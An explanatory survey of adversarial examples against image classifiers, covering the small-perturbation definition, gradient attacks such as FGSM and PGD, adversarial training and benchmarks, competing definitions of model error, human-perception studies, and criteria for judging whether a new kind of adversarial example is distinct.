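# Adversarial examples beyond small perturbations: which candidates are a new kind, and how to tell

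## The familiar adversarial example and what its definition assumes

An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning model fail. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "garbage truck", and most of that research concerns one way of attacking them. The attacker starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes it so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier gives it a different one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this familiar kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the name "adversarial example". In one demonstration, they altered assorted photographs, without visibly changing them, until AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

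Researchers have since found many other ways to make a classifier fail, and some claim to have found a new kind of adversarial example. Judging such a claim requires a precise definition of the old kind, including the parts that usually go unstated.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The classifier is a function f that assigns each such list one of k labels.

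This function is learned from data rather than written by hand. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that a learning algorithm takes a function with adjustable parameters and fits it to a dataset of inputs and their correct outputs. Google's Inception classifier, for example, learned from millions of labelled images. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights, which are numbers that multiply the network's inputs and intermediate results. The network computes a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the label with the highest probability.

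Fitting requires a measure of how badly the model is doing. This measure is the loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that depends on the parameters θ, the image x and the right label y. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that give how fast the loss rises as that number goes up. During training, the algorithm computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker runs the same computation but keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then knows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

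### The formula and its measures of size

The standard definition goes as follows. Given an image x with right label y, find an image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker may give it. The bars with the small p stand for an Lp norm, a measure of size. Three norms cover most of the research:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however large the change.
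- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Suppose an attacker changes each of 1,000 pixels by 0.05. The perturbation measures 1,000 in L0, about 1.6 in L2 and 0.05 in L∞. Turning one black pixel white measures 1 in all three, so it is a much smaller change by L0 but twenty times larger by L∞.

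Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest L2 change that produced it. This is a targeted attack, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Most attackers now fix a budget for the size of the perturbation and look for the perturbation within that budget that maximizes the loss. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) state the task this way in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. A high loss usually means a wrong label, and the loss, unlike the label, has a gradient that attackers can follow.

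### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that simple arithmetic can explain why changes nobody can see flip a classifier's answer. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier far simpler than a neural network, which multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a cat picture scores 0.2.

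The attacker may change each pixel by 0.05, a twentieth of the range from black to white and too little to notice in any one pixel. He darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5, from 0.2 to −0.3, and the classifier now labels the cat a dog.

Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.016, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. In general, the attacker shifts the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same average size, changing each input by one brightness level out of 255 would move the score by almost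 6.

Real networks show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small MNIST network to 0% accuracy with perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise averaging 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. The arithmetic of the linear case may not explain the failures of deep networks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that explanation.

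### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its sign. For a linear model, this is the best possible attack within an L∞ budget. For a neural network, it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image changes. In 2014, the approximation was good enough to make one of the networks tested mislabel 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.25.

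The obvious improvement is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of a defence. With an L∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Pick a random starting image within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
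3. If any pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range for an image. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

FGSM is PGD with a single full-sized step from x. For several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That conjecture has held up fairly well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four defended classifiers under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, a stronger mixture of attacks. Accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under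 AutoAttack.

Both methods need the network's weights, so they are white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. One black-box method is to build a substitute model, attack it, and hope for transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made against one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer in 2013. Adversarial digits made against one network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with half as many units per layer, while larger random noise caused no errors. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer, but they work much less often than on the model they were made against.

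### Training against the attack

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the training algorithm attacks the model's own training images as it goes and fits the model to the attacked versions with their original labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%.

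Mądry and colleagues put the idea into one expression:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of perturbations open to the attacker. The inner part is the attack, which searches S for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to keep that loss low. If training drove this loss close to zero, no perturbation in S could fool the model on the training images, but this guarantee wouldn't cover perturbations outside S.

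Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% against white-box attacks and over 64% against transferred ones. Most researchers now compare defences on the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), which uses AutoAttack. An undefended network there has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

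*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 defended models on the leaderboard with the best undefended ones. ImageNet, in the second row, is a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best undefended clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

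After more than a decade of work, the best listed defence is still wrong on a quarter of CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and someone may have done better since. Both top models use a technique that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) call *MeanSparse*, which thins out the network's internal features after training. An attack they designed specifically against it reduced the improvement on a small test network to between 2 and 4 points. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because a better attack can only lower it.

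It is also a narrow measure, because a model can keep the same label under small changes to each test photograph and still draw the line between a lion and a golden retriever somewhere people would not. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to set a given classifier against another, that classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is chance level. The majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The researchers were looking for the classifiers' weak spots, so these are not everyday error rates. But 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures also agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another (67.3% against 81.3%).

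### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that there is an original input, that any input close enough to it has the same meaning, and that failure means a changed label. All three assumptions are reasonable for the attacks described so far, but each fails for some other attack.

Without an original x, there is nothing to measure a distance from and no label y to carry over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask whether the attacker chooses the original or is given it. One of their examples is a person who puts on a disguise before stepping in front of a face-recognition camera. The defender never sees his undisguised face, so it doesn't matter how closely the disguise resembles it.

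The definition depends most on its assumption about distance. It assigns x′ the original's label y without asking a person to check, and relies on ε being small enough that the label still applies. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel, it loses any difference below 1/255, and a classifier should not react to differences that the file format discards. Yet their own MNIST attacks used ε = 0.25, about 64 times that threshold. They defended this larger ε differently, arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper and that people can easily read the altered digits. This judgement about one dataset may well be correct, but it does not follow from the size of ε.

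An Lp norm is a crude measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes many of its values a great deal, though it still shows the same thing. Two perturbations of equal size can also look quite different, because a norm limits the total change but lets the attacker choose where to make it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this with the L1 norm, which sums the sizes of all the changes. They kept the L1 limit fixed and forbade large changes to any single value. The attacks spread their changes over more of the image and kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. Mądry and colleagues, who used L∞ throughout, also called for fuller notions of similarity.

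The formula also assumes one of several possible definitions of error, counting an attack as successful only when the model's answer differs from y. If a change actually turned a 3 into an 8 and the model still answered "3", the formula would count that answer as correct. Also, not every attacker cares about labels. Gilmer and colleagues treat a labelling error as the attacker's aim, but they add that if he could reach his real goal more easily without one, the framework may be missing something important about the system's security.

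OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses a much broader definition that drops all three assumptions. It counts any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow (2018) prefers this definition, though he concedes that the field has no accepted one. He says he feels somewhat entitled to push a definition because he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, also adopt the broader definition. For them, the important thing is that an adversary supplied the input, which need not be special in any other way.

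The broad definition fits security better, since real attackers do not keep their changes within an Lp budget. It is less useful for distinguishing kinds of attack, because almost anything an attacker might try satisfies it. It also leaves "mistake" undefined. An input that was not made from a labeled original has no label to copy, so someone has to decide what the right answer was.

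## When a model's answer counts as wrong

Suppose a model reads a handwritten 3 correctly and an attacker then alters the image. Whether the model's new answer counts as wrong depends on what it is compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had compared such answers with three different things.

### Three definitions

Let f be the model, x the original image and x′ the altered one. Let c be the function that gives the right answer for any image, so that c(x) is what the standard formula calls y. An altered image within the attacker's budget is adversarial under

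- prediction change, if f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model's answer differs from its own answer on the original;
- corrupted instance, if f(x′) ≠ c(x): the model's answer differs from the right answer for the original;
- error region, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the model's answer differs from the right answer for the altered image.

Diochnos and colleagues place Szegedy's 2013 work under prediction change and Mądry's framework under corrupted instance.

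The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. The model must be right about the original input, which makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent. The alteration must leave the right answer unchanged, which makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent. An invisible change to a photograph the model classifies correctly meets both conditions, so people who worked on small perturbations seldom had to choose between the definitions.

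The definitions give different results when either condition fails. If the model misread the 3 as an 8 before any attack, that would already be a failure under the corrupted-instance definition. Under prediction change, there would be a failure only if the attack changed the answer, and a change to the correct 3 would count.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three under which every adversarial example is a mistake by the model. Their best argument is that a model that gives the right answer for every possible image has no adversarial examples under this definition, whatever the budget. Under the other two, the same model counts as failing once the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, because it correctly changes its answer.

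Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that, in practice, researchers usually can't measure the error region directly because they have no labels for the altered images. They use the corrupted-instance definition instead, as do the standard benchmarks, which give each altered image the original's label. Diochnos and colleagues accept this as an approximation but not as the definition.

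### How far the numbers can diverge

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem much simpler than reading digits. An input is a row of 100 bits, and the right answer is "yes" when every bit on a hidden list is 1. The model has to learn which bits are on the list. FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, starts with all 100 bits on its own list and removes any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example.

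If the hidden list has 20 bits, only about one random row in a million is a "yes", so a training set of 7,232 rows almost never contains one. The model then keeps requiring all 100 bits, but it is wrong on only about one random row in a million.

Robustness here means the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed. A random row has about 50 zeros. To move the model from "no" to "yes", the attacker must turn all of them into 1s, so robustness is about 50 under prediction change, and nearly the same under corrupted instance. But only about ten of those zeros fall on the hidden list. If the attacker flips these ten, the right answer becomes "yes" and the model still answers "no", which is now wrong. Error-region robustness is therefore about 10, a fifth of what the other definitions give for the same model.

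### One digit, four alterations

The same thing can happen to the handwritten 3. The table lists four possible results of altering it, and whether each result is adversarial under each definition.

| Case | What people see now | Model's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) | 5 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| (c) | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
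| (d) | Nothing legible | 3 | No | No | Only if "no valid label" can be the right answer |

Case (a) is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, in which the model's answer changes although the right answer stays the same. The familiar small-perturbation examples are of this kind. Case (b) is an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the right answer changes to another valid label but the model's answer stays the same. Researchers have produced images of digits that are examples of case (b).

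In case (c) the model has made no error, yet a benchmark that copies the original's label records a successful attack. Adversarial training also copies the original's label. If the attacker's budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, training penalises the model for any answer but 3 on an image of a 5, which pushes the model towards case (b).

Case (d) depends on which answers c may give. If the right answer has to be one of the ten digits, an unreadable image has no right answer, and the error-region test has nothing to compare the model's answer with. If c may also answer "no valid label", the model's 3 is a mistake, but so is every other answer a ten-output classifier can give on any unreadable image, including static that no attacker designed. Some would say this is hardly the model's fault. Reznik and colleagues note that designers train such classifiers to tell classes of objects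 apart, not to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects. The mistake counts more heavily against a system that can decline to answer, for example through a confidence threshold, but labels the unreadable image anyway.

### Asking people for the right answer

Digits and photographs have no c to look up, so experimenters use an oracle instead, usually a panel of people. The oracle's answers depend on which responses the experimenter allows.

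How often people agree with a model about an adversarial image can depend on which labels they are offered. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines give to such images, even those that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images. It attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses by participants, who picked from a short list the label that suited some superficial feature, such as a colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. If a panel has no "none of these" option, its members have to label even an unreadable image, and their choice can be recorded as the right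 answer although none of them believes it.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) asked people to sort small colour photographs into ten classes or choose "cannot tell". On unaltered pictures, they named the right class 85% of the time and chose "cannot tell" 7% of the time. On the two most heavily altered sets, they chose "cannot tell" 78% and 83% of the time, though the model kept its original label throughout. This was a pilot with five people, and those last two figures rest on 23 and 12 judgements. It shows that people use the "cannot tell" option when they have it, but it is too small to show precisely where pictures stop being readable.

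Asking people how confident they are also helps, though less. In the two-label experiment by Reznik and colleagues, people also marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. Choices marked "certain" matched the majority of the other viewers about 93% of the time, but still matched the targeted models only at chance. So people's disagreements with the models on those choices do not come from guessing. But someone who is certain that a picture shows a lion and not a garbage truck may only mean that it looks more like a lion.

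### When the perturbation moves people too

A panel is useful as an oracle only if the attack on the model doesn't also fool the panel. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. If the right answer is whatever people answer, people can't be wrong, so the researchers used the label of the unaltered photograph instead. This applies the corrupted-instance definition to people. They also kept the changes small enough, in their judgement, that a viewer with unlimited time would still give that label.

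The researchers built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because such perturbations transfer better, and gave the networks an extra layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is enough to be visible. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of noise patterns, and chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its statistics but broke its alignment with the picture.

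Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the flipped control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of viewers, and puts the average rise in errors over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points.

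To test whether the perturbation had only degraded the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which neither label was right, since degradation alone would not favour one wrong label over the other. Viewers might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted label more often than chance for all three pairs of labels.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people without changing the true class, because viewers with enough time generally still gave the original label. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to sort cats and dogs at the same perturbation budget, and they erred on 13.5% of the attacked pictures against 8.9% of the controls. The original label still holds, since most people gave it, but the perturbations had some effect even without a time limit. Some of that effect may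 come from perturbations that happen to cover a distinguishing part of the animal.

Their main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, with nearly 400 people in each experiment and no time limit. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class that the photograph didn't show. They had to pick the version that looked more like a named class, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2 levels, they picked the version perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time, which is slightly but reliably above chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to label single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The perturbation influences how people compare two nearly identical pictures, but it doesn't change what they think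 either picture shows.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got a far larger effect by changing the network that made the perturbations. They showed pictures for 200 milliseconds to a pool of 119 people, who chose among nine animal categories. They limited the perturbations to an L2 distance of 30; two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of that size leaves people's answers stable, and perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected them. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

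All three perturbations were the same size, so their direction made the difference. Adversarially trained networks are good at finding the directions that people respond to.

It is harder to say whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled their viewers or turned pictures of one animal into pictures of another, because no viewer had unlimited time to look. But the effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that the pictures had acquired real features of the new animal. If so, many of them belong to case (c), and a network that gives the new label is right. Others may belong to case (d), because viewers had to name one of nine animals even when they could no longer make anything out.

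This need not undermine the usual benchmarks. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of at most about 6 in a picture of the size that Gaziv and colleagues used. Perturbations made with their most effective network had to reach a distance of 9 before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time. Copying the original's label is therefore probably safe at benchmark budgets, unless someone finds a better way to change people's answers, and Gaziv and colleagues call their results lower bounds. They also found that perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as comparable adversarially trained networks. At intermediate sizes, the network's answer has often changed while people's hasn't, and those are real mistakes. At larger sizes both have changed, so a benchmark that copies labels will count correct answers as failures.

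A model's answer can be wrong even if the perturbation also has a small influence on people. If 52% of viewers find one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another, it still shows an omelette, and a model that labels it a cat is wrong. But the influence is evidence that the perturbation isn't meaningless noise. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and that networks give them far more weight.

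Pictures are difficult to label when a panel splits on them. If six people out of ten see a 5 and four see a 3, a majority rule makes the model's 3 a mistake, while a rule requiring nine votes out of ten leaves the picture without a valid label. The split isn't always random error, because people may differ consistently. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) fine-tuned networks to individual viewers' answers, which raised accuracy by about 2 percent, and then made pictures intended to manipulate particular people. Reznik and colleagues add that each person may have individual weak spots that remain undiscovered because experimenters can't probe a brain as they probe a network. Anyone who claims to have produced case (b) or (d) needs to report how long people looked, which answers they could give and how many had to agree, because changing any of these can move a picture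 from one row of the table to another.

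## What would make a kind of adversarial example distinct

Researchers have not agreed on when a new way of fooling a model counts as a new kind of adversarial example. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes an attack that adds computer-generated fog to a photograph and adjusts the fog until the classifier gives a wrong label chosen by the attacker. This attack is new if kinds are defined by how the image is changed. It isn't new if they are defined by how the model fails, because the picture still shows the same thing and the model's answer has changed, as happens with small perturbations. If kinds are defined by the attacker's circumstances, it matters whether the attacker has to hide the fog from anyone.

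### Sorting by attacker

Gilmer and colleagues focus on who supplied the input, so they classify attackers instead of inputs. They describe an attacker by his goal, his knowledge of the model, whether he moves before or after the defender, and his action space, the set of things he may do to the input. They list five action spaces. The examples below follow theirs, except the ostriches, which come from Szegedy's 2013 work.

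| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | The photographs that AlexNet labelled as ostriches |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | An ordinary-sounding voicemail that makes a voice assistant unlock a security system |
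| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | Malware that still does its job |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A command played to a voice assistant when nobody is there to hear it |

This list is based on what real attackers need. People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to keep his changes small, and a defence against small changes won't stop him. It also matters who moves first. If the pirate has to settle on one way of altering his streams, the defender can collect examples and train a filter on them, but if he can study the finished filter first, he can tailor his changes to evade it.

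But an action space describes the attack rather than the image. An attacker who may submit anything can still submit a photograph with an invisible perturbation. The same file could then belong in the first row or the last, depending on what its sender was allowed to submit.

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life. It first separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones. Its main classes for predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. An evasion attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, a poisoner tampers with its training, and a privacy attacker extracts information about the model or its training data. These classes are too broad to distinguish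 the invisible perturbation from the fog, since both are evasion.

### Sorting by failure or by transformation

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) sorts adversarial examples by what goes wrong in the model. It argues that the term "adversarial example" covers "a series of model limitations", some perhaps undiscovered, and calls for a precise definition of each. It defines two kinds, sensitivity-based and invariance-based.

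One of their experiments shows why a single definition isn't enough. A classifier labels points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point has 500 coordinates, but the classifier uses only 490 of them to compute its distance from the centre. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere, shifting part of its distance into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner sphere. The right answer is still "outer", so this is a sensitivity-based example. The attacker can also push a point on the inner sphere along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer one. The classifier still labels it "inner" even though the right answer has changed, which makes this an invariance-based example.

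The sensitivity attack doesn't work from the inner sphere and the invariance attack doesn't work from the outer one, so anyone who tried only one attack would miss the failure that the other exposes. But the same ten missing coordinates explain both failures, which shows that two kinds of failure can have the same cause.

Sorting adversarial examples by transformation is the simplest method, since it only requires a name for what happened to the picture, such as fog, snow, rotation or a change of colour. But every new image filter would then count as a new kind. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tests five attacks that change only colours, including one that alters lightness and another that alters hue and saturation. Few people would call these five different kinds of adversarial example.

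Xie and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem when they designed a defence that guesses which group of attacks an input belongs to and sends it to a part of the network that specialises in that group. They decided against one specialist per attack because the model would grow without limit as people invented attacks, and because many attacks overlap. Against seven attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, average robust accuracy was 26.0% with a single group, 29.7% with two, 31.9% with six and 31.5% with seven. This is only weak support for broad kinds, because the best result used nearly one group per attack. But more than half of the improvement came from the first split, and separating all seven attacks brought no further gain.

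### Five tests

No standard set of tests exists for deciding whether a candidate is new. The five below put together arguments that researchers have made separately.

1. Definition: does some input meet the new condition and not the old one? Jacobsen and colleagues separate their two kinds this way.
2. Action space: does the attacker do something that no old budget describes? This comes from the way Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers.
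3. Method: does the old algorithm produce the new example once someone changes a sign or a bound? If it does, that counts against a new kind. The argument draws on Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, who treat PGD as one algorithm that takes a different step for each norm.
4. Defence: can a model resist either one and fail against the other? Kang and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh have both measured this.
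5. Cause: does the new example come from a different property of the model? Jacobsen and colleagues suggest this when they write that each limitation may stem from a different shortcoming of learning.

The condition that defines a new kind of adversarial example must concern both the right answer and the model's answer. Otherwise, every image filter would pass the definition test. For example, some inputs meet the condition "the picture contains fog" and the old kinds of adversarial example don't, but that condition only names a transformation.

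The method test also needs some judgement. Kang and colleagues attack images by running PGD on the coefficients that JPEG compression uses, or on a map of how far to move each pixel. This changes what the attacker adjusts, which is more than a new bound, but the search is the same. A new algorithm also doesn't prove a new kind. Under an L1 budget, the standard PGD step changes only one pixel value at a time, so Tramèr and Boneh wrote a faster algorithm that changes many at once but finds the same sort of perturbation.

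The defence and cause tests depend on experiments, and the results are less tidy than one might hope.

### Whether robustness carries over

If training a model against one attack also protects it against another, the two attacks probably exploit much the same weakness. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested for this on 100 classes of ImageNet. They trained networks against five types of attack (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic warping, which bends the image) and tested each network on 32 attacks, which covered all five types at a range of sizes.

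Training against L2 attacks worked almost as well against L∞ attacks as training against L∞ attacks did, and it worked better against all other types. Training against strong warps improved accuracy on strong warps but reduced it on all other types. This evidence suggests that warping is less similar to L∞ attacks than L2 attacks are.

Kang and colleagues then extended the comparison to eight types of attack, including fog, snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes laid over the image. They scored each network by its accuracy at six attack sizes, relative to the best accuracy of networks trained against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network matched that best accuracy. Budgets in the table are in brightness levels from 0 to 255, and the last column averages the scores for L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

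| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Average of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training against L2 or L∞, the two usual norms, gives a good deal of protection against the other and much less against the remaining six. How much protection carries over depends on the budget. When the L∞ budget increased from 8 to 32, the L∞ score rose by about 6 points and the L2 score fell by 30. Someone who tested only the larger budget might conclude that L2 and L∞ attacks have little in common.

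These networks trained on one attack at a time, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that even a network trained on both can't always resist both. In their invented task, a model has to work out whether a hidden number is +1 or −1. It gets one strong clue, which usually equals the hidden number, and many weak clues, each mostly random but leaning slightly toward that number.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each leaning the right way by 0.02 with a typical random spread of 1. One weak clue is nearly useless, but their sum leans the right way by 200 with a typical spread of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker who can change every clue by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400, which makes its sign wrong about 98% of the time, while the strong clue hardly moves. An L1 attacker who can make changes totalling 2 reverses the strong clue but shifts the sum by at most 2.

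A model that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the L∞ attacker but is vulnerable to the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true for a model that relies on the sum. Combining the clues doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh show that any model's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, which is the error of a model that always predicts "+1".

A network can resist one kind of attack and fail against another, but training against both can make it resist both. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of real images, a network trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against them. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could instead rotate each picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. A network trained only against rotations and shifts scored 0.0% against L∞ attacks. A network trained against both scored 65.7% when the attacker could pick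 whichever attack worked better on each picture, about 5 points below the first network's accuracy against L∞ attacks alone.

Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker split the budget between two types of perturbation, for example by using half the rotation and half the L∞ noise. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The rotation result is also relevant to the action-space test, since rotation helps an L∞ attacker in a way that more pixel noise does not.

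The conflict with colour attacks looks worse. Xie and colleagues trained several existing defences on two Lp attacks and five colour attacks together. On CIFAR-100, one of these defences kept 25.5% accuracy against an L∞ attack but only 2.9% against the colour attack ACE. Another kept 30.3% against ACE but only 4.7% against L∞. Their own defence kept 37.4% against ACE and 13.6% against L∞, a better balance but still well below the first defence's accuracy against L∞.

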